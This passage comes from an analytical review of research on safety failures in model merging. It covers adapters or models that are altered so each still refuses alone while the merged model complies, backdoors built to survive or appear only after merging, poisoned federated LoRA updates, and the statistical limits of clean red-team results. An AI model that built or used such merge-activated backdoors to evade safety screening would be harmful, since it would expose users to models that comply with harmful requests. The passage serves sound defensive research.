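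I = L(1, 1) − L(1, 0) − L(0, 1) + L(0, 0) ≈ L(1, 1) − L(0, 0)

because L(1, 0), L(0, 1) and L(0, 0) are nearly equal. By this measure, almost the whole collapse of refusal comes from interaction, as in the invented example with the weights u and v.

The same map also shows the compliance loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the harmful reply. Each adapter alone lowered this loss partway, and the two together lowered it steeply. Each adapter had therefore moved the model partway toward complying, even though the model still refused, so part of the combined effect may be simple addition. The map covers a single pair of adapters and uses the same set of harmful instructions that the adapters were trained on, so the balance between addition and interaction could differ for other requests.

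Several checks suggest that the failure is not limited to one arrangement of adapters. The control merges with a coding adapter indicate that it depends on the match between the two adapters. On Llama 3 8B, the experimenters also spread the effect over three and then four adapters, and the full set still produced a high harmful response rate. With three adapters, the average rate for a single adapter was lower than with two. If a set of three produces the effect only when all three are combined, testing every pair would also miss it.

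### Well-known models with altered weights

Li and colleagues showed in April 2026 that the same failure can occur when people merge whole fine-tuned models. Their attack, TrojanMerge, jointly alters the weights of two finished models so that each still refuses harmful requests on its own but the merged model complies.

The experiments involved nine models from three families, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each family had a pretrained base model and two fine-tuned models to merge on top of it, so there were only three merged pairs. The fine-tuned models were ones that people really use, such as the Llama 2 chat model and Tulu 2, an instruction-following model built on Llama 2. Li and colleagues merged each altered pair in four ways, using task arithmetic, DARE, TIES and KnOTS. KnOTS first expresses all the updates in a shared set of directions. The table gives the harmful response rates on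 AdvBench for these merges and for merges of the unaltered originals.

| Family | Unaltered pair | Altered pair, task arithmetic | DARE | TIES | KnOTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.9% | 71.9% | 76.9% | 66.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3 | 3.1% | 81.0% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral | 24.0% | 85.4% | 74.2% | 83.1% | 80.0% |

Every altered merge answered most of the harmful requests. At the settings in the table, the deletions in TIES and DARE did not break up a carefully fitted pair. Where Li and colleagues had not fixed the settings in advance, they searched for those that gave the highest rate, so the figures show how bad a merge can be rather than what a typical user would get.

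Li and colleagues built their attack with harmful requests from JailbreakBench and tested it on AdvBench, whereas *Colluding LoRA* used the same list for both. Their AdvBench rates are therefore less likely to depend on a close match between training and test requests.

Some of the altered models had become less safe even before merging, so some of the harm may not be new. The Llama 3 results give a lower limit on how much is. The two altered models answered 23.3% and 3.1% of the requests on their own, so at most 26.4% of the requests were answered by at least one of them. The merged model answered 81.0%. Assuming that each model would give the same kind of reply if asked again, at least 54.6% of the requests were refused by both altered models but answered by the merged one. Even on this cautious reading, the Llama 3 pair is a counterexample to the general rule.

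In the task arithmetic merges, the rates were highest when the two coefficients added up to 1, which makes the merged model a weighted average of the two altered ones. Simply adding the updates' effects cannot make an averaged model answer a request that both of its parts refuse. More than half of the requests were of that kind, so the updates must interact. The loss map suggests the same conclusion for the Shakespeare and mathematics pair, but this argument doesn't depend on reading values off a picture.

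The altered models scored between 5.3 and 16.0 percentage points lower on MMLU than the originals, with the largest drops in the Mistral family. Anyone who compared an altered copy with the original would have reason to be suspicious, but not to suspect a loss of refusal in particular. *Colluding LoRA* reports no such drop, so the damage seems specific to this method.

Li and colleagues also merged their altered models using a method from Hammoud and colleagues that uses safety data to choose how much of each model to include. The method gave nearly all the weight to one model. Li and colleagues count this as a failure of the defense because it could not find a safe and balanced merge. A user might see it more favorably, since getting back essentially one of the original models at least avoids the dangerous combination.

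### The two halves of a single adapter

Checking parts one by one can also miss a failure inside a single adapter. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their private data and send only their weight changes to a central server. In the systems it examined, each participant sends the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter, A and B, separately. The server checks each matrix, averages all the A matrices and all the B matrices, and multiplies the two averages to get the update. Nobody checks the product, which is what changes the model. Dong and colleagues constructed matrices that look statistically normal individually but push the product toward a harmful update.

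With two malicious participants out of ten, the perplexity of ChatGLM 6B, a Chinese and English language model, rose from 21.3 to 70.1. The share of Llama 7B's replies with openly malicious content rose from 1.4% to 6.6%. Other effects were uneven, and Llama 13B matched the reference answers slightly better than before on one measure. The damage was mainly worse or biased text, and the experiments did not measure whether the models still refused harmful requests.

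"Benign" also has a weaker meaning here, namely that the numbers in a matrix fall within the usual range. Nobody can load half an adapter and ask it questions, so the separate halves have no behavior to compare with that of the whole. The study supports the general point that a check has to cover whatever changes the model, but it isn't another case of harm that appears only in combination, in the sense used for whole adapters and models.

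### How much depends on a trigger and on a single author

In MergeBackdoor, the harmful behavior appears only when an input contains the trigger, so most people who use the merged model never see it. With *Colluding LoRA* and TrojanMerge, any user who makes a harmful request can get an answer. These two failures are therefore easier to discover, because anyone who sends the merged model a list of plain harmful requests will see it comply. They are also more direct evidence that tests of the parts can miss a loss of refusal. MergeBackdoor adds a reason to doubt that a quick test of the merged model would be enough, since the test may not include the trigger.

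In all three studies, a single team made both parts and fitted them to each other. To use such a pair, an attacker would have to publish both parts and get someone to combine them. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues removed the need to publish both. They trained one model to refuse harmful requests when used alone, with or without a trigger, and to comply with triggered requests after someone merges it with other models that the attacker has never seen.

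Chen and colleagues used partner models that other people had fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or using several languages. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3.5 9B. They sent each model 120 AdvBench requests kept out of training. The altered model alone complied with none of them, with or without the trigger. After merging with one or two partners by task arithmetic, TIES or DARE, it complied with between 85.8% and 95.8% of the triggered requests. When the unaltered base model replaced the altered one, the rate never exceeded 6.7%.

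Those figures come from a search for refusal phrases, which tends to overcount harmful replies. When a language model was used to grade the replies and only clearly harmful content counted as a success, every triggered rate was still above 71%. Some merged models also answered more harmful requests than they should have without the trigger, up to 17.5% by the phrase search and up to about a third by the language model grading. With only 120 requests, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

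Merging can either suppress a harmful behavior or bring it out, and in both cases a test of the part alone would give the wrong answer. Suppression is the result one would normally expect, because the other parts dilute the update that carries the behavior. Chen and colleagues saw this with an older type of attack that they adapted for comparison. Before any merge, the backdoor in a Llama model succeeded on 90.8% of triggered requests. Its success rate fell to 6.7% after a task arithmetic merge with two partners, although it was 91.7% after a TIES merge. Their own attack had no success before the merge and a high success rate after it.

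The altered model can make a merge look safer. The attacker in this scenario offers it as a model that improves safety. Adding it to a merge of a coding model and a multilingual model raised the safety score on plain HarmBench requests from 73.8% to 83.3%, while the coding score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%. A developer who tested both versions of the merge without knowing the trigger would have good reason to keep the altered model.

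The four studies place different demands on the attacker:

| Study | Who made the parts | Trigger in the input | What the merged model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Attacker made all the parts that share the backdoor | Needed | Gives the attacker's label almost every time |
| *Colluding LoRA* | Attacker made both | Not needed | Answers 91.1% or 100.0% of AdvBench requests on Qwen2.5 7B, depending on the judge |
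| Li and colleagues | Attacker altered both | Not needed | Answers 71.9% to 85.4% of AdvBench requests after task arithmetic |
| Chen and colleagues | Attacker made one, strangers made the rest | Needed | Answers 85.8% to 95.8% of triggered AdvBench requests |

No study in the table combines the two most worrying features, a failure that needs no trigger and an attacker who controls only one part. All the studies used fairly small models, with at most about nine billion weights. The counterexamples still hold, but much larger models remain untested.

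Chen and colleagues also offer a geometric argument for why parts like theirs can exist. Picture all possible settings of a model's weights as points in a space, and let S be the region where the model refuses well enough. A part θ lies in S, and merging moves it by some further amount ν, whose length is at most ρ. If the merged model θ + ν lies outside S, then the straight line from θ to θ + ν must cross the edge of S somewhere. The crossing point is no further from θ than ρ, so

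distance from θ to the edge of S ≤ ρ

Every part that is safe alone and unsafe after merging therefore starts close enough to the edge of S for one merge to move it outside. Such a part exists if there is a point on the edge where a possible merge would push the weights outward. A model that starts slightly inside S from that point will leave S after a short push in the same direction.

Neither half of the argument depends on anyone's intentions, so it applies equally to a part that a well-meaning developer happened to leave near the edge. Chen and colleagues think ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to put a model there, which is why they needed a special method. The theorem does not settle whether they are right, because it shows only that the part is within ρ of the edge, and a merge can move the weights a long way. Ordinary chat models can lose much of their refusal after a little fine-tuning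 on harmless data, so many of them may already lie within that distance. The merge also has to push the weights in a direction that crosses the edge for the failure to appear.

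## The view that harm in a merged model comes from a harmful part

In every harmful merge described so far, an experimenter had prepared at least one part for the purpose. Someone who merges ordinary downloads faces a more familiar risk, that one of them is already harmful. On the opposing view, nearly all of the danger comes from such downloads, because ordinary merging passes on what the parts share, weakens what only one of them has, and seldom produces a behavior that none of them had. If that is right, safety teams should focus on screening parts.

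Screening individual parts also takes far fewer tests than screening combinations. A repository can check 20 adapters in 20 tests, but those adapters form 190 pairs and more than a million larger sets. Removing a harmful file protects everyone who would have merged it with any others.

Early evidence fitted this view. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment along with expertise. To prevent this, they treated safety as another skill to maximize when merging.

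### Misalignment that the parts share, or that only one has

In September 2026, Zhou and Rodolà published a detailed test of how merging affects unwanted behavior. They built on emergent misalignment, an effect in which fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field makes it misaligned in general. They used public adapters for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice. These adapters made the models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as what to do when bored or how the model would rule the world. A judge model rated the answers, and a person who labeled 62 of them agreed with it 90% of the time.

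Zhou and Rodolà then mixed pairs of adapters in varying proportions:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂

λ is the partner's share of the mixture. They rescaled each partner to the size of the first adapter, so that the same λ meant the same dilution for every partner. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment survived, as a percentage of a baseline. The baseline is the weighted average of the two adapters' rates if the partner is misaligned, and the misaligned adapter's rate alone if the partner is benign.

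| Partner's share (λ) | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

When a misaligned adapter was merged with another misaligned adapter, 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment remained at every proportion tested, compared with about 1% when it was merged with a benign adapter at equal weight. A developer who screened each adapter would have rejected both misaligned ones before merging them.

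The experiments also give a reason to test parts before merging, not only after. Adding a benign partner removed the broad misalignment sooner than the narrow behavior the adapter was trained to produce. When the partner made up 40% of the mixture, the Qwen model with the medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà tested 28 combinations of adapter and mixing proportion. The narrow behavior clearly persisted more in 22 of them, and the broad misalignment clearly persisted more in none. The pattern was the same with two other benign partners, one for mathematics and one for retrieval.

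Someone who tested only the merged model, with general questions, might therefore conclude that it was safe even though it still gave dangerous medical advice. Testing the adapter with the same questions before the merge would have shown the misalignment at full strength.

Zhou and Rodolà attribute this to greater redundancy in the narrow behavior. When they randomly deleted 40% of an adapter's entries, the Qwen model kept about 30% of the narrow behavior, while the broad misalignment never exceeded about 10%. The merging method also mattered. With a benign partner at a share of 0.1, the Qwen model kept 85% of the broad misalignment after a plain linear merge but 48% after a TIES merge.

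The size of the adapters mattered even more. When Zhou and Rodolà left the adapters at their natural sizes, the retrieval adapter removed both kinds of bad behavior at a share of 10%. A strong, well-behaved adapter can evidently remove almost all the bad behavior from a merge, which is good for safety but makes it hard to tell afterwards that one of the parts was bad.

### A skill that no merge could assemble

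The same paper tested whether merging can produce an ability that the parts lack. It used activation oracles, adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal activations. One oracle was trained to classify activations, a second to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third to do both. The test task, which none of them had trained on, was to find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal.

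On Qwen3 8B, neither single-task oracle found the word more than 9.5% of the time. The jointly trained oracle found it 23.7% of the time, more than the other two combined. Merges of the two single-task oracles found it between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time. The best merge did slightly better than either parent but reached only 53% of the joint oracle's score. On classification, which one parent had learned directly, it reached 84% of the joint oracle's performance.

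The geometry of the updates helps to explain the gap. Write ΔW_c and ΔW_q for the updates of the classification and question-answering oracles. Every weighted merge of the two has the form

αΔW_c + βΔW_q

so all such merges lie in one plane within the huge space of possible updates. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the point in that plane nearest to the joint oracle's update, by choosing α and β to minimize

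‖ΔW_joint − αΔW_c − βΔW_q‖²

The nearest point on the plane accounted for only 37% of the squared length of the joint update on Qwen3 8B and 30% on Gemma 2 9B, so the angles between the joint update and the plane were about 53 and 57 degrees. Giving every module of the network its own α and β raised the shares only to 40% and 33%. The two parents were nearly orthogonal, so they were not canceling each other. Training on both tasks together had moved the weights in directions that training on each task separately had not.

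Distance in weight space does not by itself prove a difference in behavior, because models with quite different weights can behave alike. Zhou and Rodolà therefore tested the missing component directly. The original model with only this component added found none of the secret words. When they gradually added the component to the nearest point in the plane, the score rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%. The skill needed the missing component, which no choice of α and β could supply. TIES can leave the plane, because it deletes entries from each update before combining them, but it did no better.

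If a dangerous skill arises only from joint training, a person who merges two harmless halves of it will probably get a weak version, which is reassuring about harm that depends on a new ability. But the evidence comes from one family of adapters and one task, and even there merging added a little ability.

### Why refusal behaves differently

This result does not show that a merge of harmless parts must be harmless. A merged model can stop refusing harmful requests because it has lost a safeguard, without gaining any new skill.

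To acquire the secret-word skill, a merge has to reach a region that lies mostly outside the plane. To lose refusal, it only has to leave the region where the model refuses, and it can often do that without leaving the plane. Take the earlier example in which the refusal margin is 4 and each part costs 2.5 at full strength. With merge coefficients s₁ and s₂, the margin is

4 − 2.5s₁ − 2.5s₂

The model complies whenever s₁ + s₂ is greater than 1.6. Half of the plane meets that condition, including the point (1, 1), where a user stacks the two adapters. The mixing experiments with misaligned adapters stayed on the line s₁ + s₂ = 1, where the margin in the example never falls below 1.5. They therefore provide much evidence about averaging but very little about stacking.

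The misalignment results hint at how weak effects can add up. If broad misalignment faded in proportion to an adapter's share, half would remain at equal weights with a benign partner. Only about 1% did, which suggests a threshold. By this measure, half of the medical update is nearly harmless, yet combining it with half of the financial update kept 95% of the misalignment on Qwen. The two halves, at least one of them too weak to matter much alone, may have crossed the threshold together. The financial half could also have caused most of the misalignment, since that adapter lost less of its effect when diluted. When a random update made up a quarter of the mixture, the financial adapter kept 87% of its broad misalignment on Qwen and the medical adapter kept 38%.

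The effect of merging on refusal also depends on the starting model. If people merge adapters made for a chat model, refusal comes from that base model, which every merge keeps at full weight, and the adapters can only weaken or reinforce it. If people merge whole chat models built on a pretrained model that never learned to refuse, refusal is part of each chat model's own update, so the merge coefficients scale it like any other skill. Merging two models that both refuse should usually produce a model that refuses. Merging in a model that never learned to refuse should weaken refusal, but screening would catch that model.

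An experiment with a small chat model, Gemma 3 1B, shows this kind of weakening. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy to refuse disguised harmful requests and another to grade medical requests by how harmful they are. The first copy refused 88.0% of the disguised requests. The second refused only 0.8%, probably because it had learned to reply with a grade, so the figure doesn't mean that it gave harmful help. Merges of the two at equal weight refused 81.1% to 85.3%, depending on the method.

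Refusal survived merging so well largely because its update was four to five times as large as the grading update. The refusal copy had learned from about 262,000 examples and the grading copy from about 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal copy on 9,000 examples too, it refused 77.0% of the requests before merging. Two of the merges then refused 58.8% and a TIES merge 69.2%. A merge that combined DARE with TIES refused only 29.2%, close to the original chat model's 28.7%, so it had lost nearly all the refusal that the extra training added. They note that the smaller training set also made the copy refuse less before merging, so the size of the update may not be the whole explanation.

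All eight merges refused at a rate between those of their two parts, as the opposing view predicts. But one of the parts hardly refused at all, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both parts refuse. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found near-zero harmful response rates in ten ordinary merges, which is more relevant evidence and also favors this view. The clearest evidence against it as a general rule remains the jointly built attacks. Li and colleagues, for example, got averaged models to answer requests that both parts refused.

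Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one part applies to the merged model only if the other parts share the behavior that the audit looked for, and they do not recommend relying on tests of the parts. A developer who merges adapters from independent sources has no grounds to assume that the adapters share that behavior.

### One bad part can be enough

Backdoor researchers have long claimed that merging weakens harm. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers and found that existing backdoor attacks, though effective in a single model, succeeded less than 20% of the time after a merge. They attributed the drop to small merge coefficients. Task arithmetic usually multiplied each update by 0.3, which was small enough to make the backdoor disappear.

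An attacker can design a backdoor to survive the dilution. Zhang and colleagues built one to work at both small and large coefficients, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time when only one of the merged models contained it. The harm could also spread beyond the bad model's own task. A model offered as a classifier of everyday objects could make the merged model mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign, even though the ability to read traffic signs came from another contributor's model. Someone testing the bad model only on everyday objects would have had no reason to check traffic signs.

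Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, found the same contrast in language models. They merged three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which contained a backdoor that made the model reply with a fixed word. A standard backdoor's success rate fell from 100% before the merge to 0% after it. A backdoor built to survive merging succeeded 91.8% to 100% of the time after the merge, depending on the merging method and the task. It succeeded every time when the number of merged tasks rose to six, and it survived a merge with a public mathematics model from Nvidia. It worked less well when the user gave the backdoored model a small share of the merge.

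Attacks that need a very strong backdoor are easier to catch. Yuan and colleagues adapted an older method from image models, and its backdoor survived merging only when they amplified it heavily. The backdoored model then scored 0% on the task it was supposed to be good at, so anyone who tested it before merging would have rejected it. Their own attack did not have this flaw, and the merged model's accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of a clean merge.

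The backdoored adapter in *LoRATK*, described earlier, is another case where one part is enough. A fixed word or a wrong label is fairly harmless, but the more recent *RogueMerge* (2026) reports a jailbreaking attack, which gets the merged model to answer harmful requests, with a success rate of 69.8%. When the user fine-tuned the attacker's model on clean data before merging, the rate fell only to 58.3%, and longer fine-tuning did not lower it further.

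These results support the claim that harm in a merge usually comes from a harmful part, but they give less support to the idea that screening will find it. The backdoors of Yuan and colleagues were present before the merge, but screening would have found them only if it included a search for hidden triggers. Even a perfect search would miss the backdoor in the model that Chen and colleagues built, which works only after a merge.

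### Merging as a repair

Averaging weakens what only one part contains, so several groups have used it to remove harmful behavior. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed cleaning a suspect model by averaging it with others from public repositories. The other models can have backdoors too, as long as the backdoors use different patterns, because averaging then weakens each one.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, applied the idea to models that grade the output of other models. They poisoned one such judge to give the top score to replies containing a trigger, which it did for 93.8% of them. They then averaged it with a second poisoned judge, which had learned to pick the better of two replies. The merged judge gave none of the triggered replies the top score, and the average score for those replies fell from 4.9 to 1.6 out of 5. Agreement with a trusted judge on clean replies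 rose from 45.0% to 53.8%.

Here merging two harmful models produced a harmless one, which seems to contradict the finding that shared misalignment survives merging. One possible reason is that the judges had learned different responses to the trigger, since one awarded scores and the other chose winners. The test also used only 80 prompts, so it could have missed a trigger that still worked a few percent of the time.

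The defense works against a fairly wide range of backdoors that were not designed to survive it. *Lethe* (2025) merged backdoored versions of Llama 2 with a clean model and, with several merging methods, reduced the attack success rate to below 10% in most cases. One of those methods, TIES, reduced accuracy on clean inputs more than the others did. Even a backdoor designed for merging can fail if the attacker's model makes up a small enough share of the merged model. Chen and colleagues' backdoor succeeded 91.7% of the time in an average of two models, but never in an average of seven, where each model's coefficient was 0.14.

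However, merging dilutes a harmful update only when the coefficients are small. A user who stacks two adapters, or follows the advice to start with coefficients of 1.0, adds every update at full strength. A good adapter might still counteract a bad one, as the retrieval adapter did, but the bad update is no longer automatically scaled down. Averaging seven models also weakens the skills people wanted from them.

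Merging can restore refusal as well as remove backdoors. Song and Zheng describe SafeMERGE, a method that merges only selected layers to preserve safety in a fine-tuned model. Adding an update that contains safety training can make a model safer, but they warn that subtracting the same update from a safe model can make it unsafe again. Merging does not inherently favor safety, so a repaired model needs its own test.

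### The safety-floor argument

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) makes the more ambitious claim that some merges cannot create new danger at all. Chat training makes models overconfident, so their stated certainty no longer matches how often they are right. To repair this, the researchers merged pretrained models with their own chat versions. This restored much of the lost calibration and often improved performance too.

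It also brings back weights from a model without full safety training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that releasing a blend of the pretrained model and its chat version still adds no new risk. They reason that the pretrained model is already public and that any such blend is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which they call the safety floor.

The first step is a fact about the models they used. They present the second as true of such blends by their nature, but they also tested nine blends each of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B on ToxiGen and WMDP. ToxiGen measures toxicity, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and a lower score is safer.

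| Chat model's share | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The paper states that no blend was less safe than the pretrained model, but its figures don't quite support this. All nine Qwen blends scored below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On WMDP, all nine Gemma blends and six of the Qwen blends showed more hazardous knowledge than either of the models they came from, by at most 2.4 points. Differences this small could be noise, and neighboring blends are so alike that nine of them provide much less evidence than nine independent tests. The results are compatible with blends being about as safe as the pretrained model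 or safer, but they don't show that this is inherently so.

The drop from the chat model is much larger than any of these differences. With 10% of the pretrained model mixed in, Gemma lost about two thirds of its advantage on ToxiGen, and Qwen lost all of it.

Neither test measures how often a model answers harmful requests. WMDP measures a model's knowledge, which the model may still refuse to share. So the second step, when applied to refusal, is an assumption with no measurements to support it.

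A blend of a pretrained model and its chat version could be more dangerous than either parent. A pretrained model is awkward to use, even for harm, because it continues text instead of following instructions. Pretrained Gemma scored 19.4% on a test of following instructions, and the chat version scored 77.1%. The blend with a 90% share of the chat model scored 76.2% and was almost as good as the chat model at hard mathematics. If this blend's refusals weakened as much as its toxicity score did, it would have most of the chat model's usefulness and much less of its caution.

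The third step depends on whose risk is at issue. A person who can already get harmful output from the pretrained model gains little from a blend that is no more capable. But a developer who replaces a chat model with a blend exposes users to a less safe product, so the risk to those users should be judged against the chat model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier urge thorough safety testing of any blend before anyone relies on it.

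Even a sound version of the argument would cover only a narrow kind of merge. A blend of a pretrained model and its chat version contains one update, roughly

θ_pre + λτ

with λ between 0 and 1. A merge of two fine-tuned models adds a second update, and that update can bring knowledge or skill that the public pretrained model never had. The pretrained model then no longer sets a lower limit on safety, because the merged model may be able to do harm that was beyond it.

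## Were the parts in the experiments really benign?

The attack studies describe their parts as benign or harmless, but their own measurements support that description much better in some cases than in others. If the parts were already harmful before merging, the studies would support the view that a merged model gets its harm from a bad part.

### The altered models in TrojanMerge

Li and colleagues call the safety scores of their six altered models "comparable" to those of the originals. The table shows how often each model answered AdvBench's 520 harmful requests when used alone, and how well it did on the MMLU exam.

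| Model | Harmful responses, original | Harmful responses, altered | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 3.1% | 26.3% | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| Tulu 2 (Llama 2) | 8.1% | 29.0% | 51.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3 chat | 1.0% | 23.3% | 65.6% | 57.1% |
| Tulu 3 (Llama 3) | 1.9% | 3.1% | 65.0% | 59.7% |
| Mistral chat | 25.0% | 23.1% | 64.1% | 48.1% |
| OpenChat 3.5 (Mistral) | 21.9% | 26.2% | 64.1% | 49.7% |

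Three of the six had clearly become less safe. The original Llama 2 chat model answered 16 of the requests, and the altered one answered 137. For Llama 3 chat, the number rose from 5 to 121, and Tulu 2 also got much worse. Chance could explain the changes in the other three. Tulu 3 went from 10 harmful answers to 16, and a model that answers about a quarter of requests can easily differ by four points between two tests. The paper's example of a minimal difference is OpenChat, which comes from the family whose refusals changed least.

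A competent tester who had the originals would therefore have flagged Llama 2 chat, Tulu 2 and Llama 3 chat from their refusals alone. The tester would also have had reason to doubt the rest, because even the smallest drop in MMLU score, Tulu 3's, was too large to be chance on an exam of about 14,000 questions. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6% to 17%, which was a weaker warning sign.

A lower exam score would not by itself make a tester suspect an attack, because honest fine-tuning often has the same effect. When Aharon and colleagues tested ordinary public adapters one at a time, three of six adapter-benchmark pairings scored worse than the base model, and only one scored clearly better. If someone offered the altered file as an exact copy of Llama 2 chat, any change would be suspicious, and comparing checksums would reveal it. But an attacker would more plausibly present the file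 as a new version with some extra training.

The damage follows from the way Li and colleagues set up the problem. They fixed exactly what the two alterations had to add up to, but only discouraged visible effects in each model, so the separate models got worse when those aims conflicted. Preserving only refusal ruined the models' ability, and the attack was left unconcealed when they preserved only ability. The Mistral models fit this trade-off, since their refusals barely changed and their exam scores fell the most, but Tulu 3 doesn't, because it lost little on either test.

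Even so, the merged models did not simply inherit their behavior, because they answered some requests that both of their parts had refused. The cautious count used earlier for Llama 3 shows this for the other two families as well. The altered Llama 2 models answered 26.3% and 29.0% of the requests, so together they covered at most 55.3%. The merged model answered 71.9%, so at least 16.6% of all requests were ones that it answered and both parts had refused. For Mistral the figure is at least 36.1%. The true shares are probably larger, since the two parts of a pair are likely to have answered many of the same requests. Llama 2 still provides the weakest evidence of the three, because both of its parts had visibly deteriorated.

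### Refusals that the adapters had practiced

The two adapters in *Colluding LoRA* pass the comparison that half of the altered TrojanMerge models fail. Each adapter alone left both the harmful response rate and the MMLU score close to the base model's. The test could also detect a harmful adapter, since a single adapter trained openly to comply had a high harmful response rate when used alone.

However, the experimenters had trained the adapters for this test. They loaded each one separately and taught it to answer harmful AdvBench requests with one fixed refusal, then tested it on other requests from the same list. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that more than 45% of AdvBench requests were near-identical to another request on the list. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% were unlike every other request, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large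 sample of school mathematics problems.

A random split of such a list puts close copies of the training requests into the test, so a rate of zero may mostly show that the adapter remembered what it had learned. HarmBench is a better check, because the adapters did not train on it and only 16% of its requests have a close match by the looser standard. On HarmBench, too, the combined model was much less safe than either adapter alone. But Golchin and Wetter found that both lists rely heavily on openly alarming phrases, such as "without getting caught", which people with bad intentions seldom use. Results on either list are therefore weak evidence of how the adapters respond to harmful requests in innocent language.

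The printed replies show signs of the refusal training. With either adapter, the model answered all four harmful requests with "Sorry, I can't help with that." It refused in plain modern English even with the Shakespeare adapter. The base model's refusals were longer and mentioned what the user had asked for.

The low rates may therefore come partly from a new habit of refusing that the adapters added, and not only from the base model's own refusals. The new habit could hide some damage to the original refusals. A tester who compared the wording of the replies as well as the rates would have noticed the change, but it would be weak evidence of an attack because an honest developer can also train a model to refuse with a standard sentence.

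The choice of judge is less of a concern here. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that inserting a refusal sentence into a harmful reply can make safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, label the reply safe. However, the adapters' printed refusals have no harmful text after them.

### What the loss maps reveal about the adapters

In the loss maps from *Colluding LoRA*, each adapter alone lowered the compliance loss partway but hardly changed the refusal loss. Because of how the loss works, these results don't show whether either adapter alone reduced the refusal margin.

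For a reply with words y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −log P(y₁) − log P(y₂ | y₁) − log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) − …

Each term in the compliance loss is computed with the earlier words of the reply already in place. The loss can therefore fall because the model has become better at continuing a harmful reply, even if it is no more likely to start one.

A partial fall in compliance loss doesn't show whether an adapter has made the model more likely to begin a harmful reply. Suppose the reply's opening word has a probability of 0.0001 and each of the next 100 words has a probability of 0.3. If an adapter raises only the later probabilities, to 0.4, the loss falls by 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about 29, but the model is no more likely to begin the reply. If the adapter instead raises only the opening word's probability, to 0.01, the loss falls by just 4.6, although the model is now 100 times more likely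 to start complying.

The refusal loss has the opposite weakness, because it hardly changes while a model is nearly certain to refuse. If the chance of refusal drops from 99.99% to 99%, the refusal loss rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a change too small to see on most maps. But the refusal margin, measured as log-odds, falls from 9.2 to 4.6. Two adapters that each did this would look as safe as the base model, but if their effects simply added, a model with both would comply about half the time.

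The flat refusal loss is therefore weaker evidence of interaction than it appears, because some of the pair's loss of refusal could come from each adapter separately reducing the margin by an amount the map is too coarse to show. A researcher could settle this by measuring the log-odds of refusal for the base model, each adapter and the pair, on the same requests.

### What a clean result proves

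Suppose a part would give harmful answers to a share p of all requests of a certain kind, and a tester sends n of them, chosen independently. The probability of seeing no harmful answer at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 520 requests, this gives the limit of about 0.6% mentioned earlier. A part that answers one harmful request in 1,000 still has a 59% chance of answering none of the 520, and ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take 2,995 requests.

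Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Finding no harmful answers in 520 requests multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. A clean AdvBench result is therefore fairly good evidence against common failures but very poor evidence against rare ones.

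These calculations assume that the requests are independent, but near-copies are not. By Golchin and Wetter's looser standard, about 57 AdvBench requests resemble no other. The remaining 463 each have at least one close match, so they form at most 231 groups. Counting each group as one request leaves at most 288 different requests and raises the upper limit to at least 1.0%. This count is pessimistic, since a model can refuse one version of a request and answer another.

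*Colluding LoRA* used only a held-out part of the list, so its upper limit is even higher. The held-out part must contain at least 56 requests, because no smaller number can produce both reported rates, 91.1% and 98.2%, after rounding. A clean result on 56 requests would leave an upper limit of 5.2%. That is far below the pair's rates of more than 90%, so the finding that the pair behaves differently from its parts still holds. The limit matters more to someone who wants to know whether one of the adapters is safe to use.

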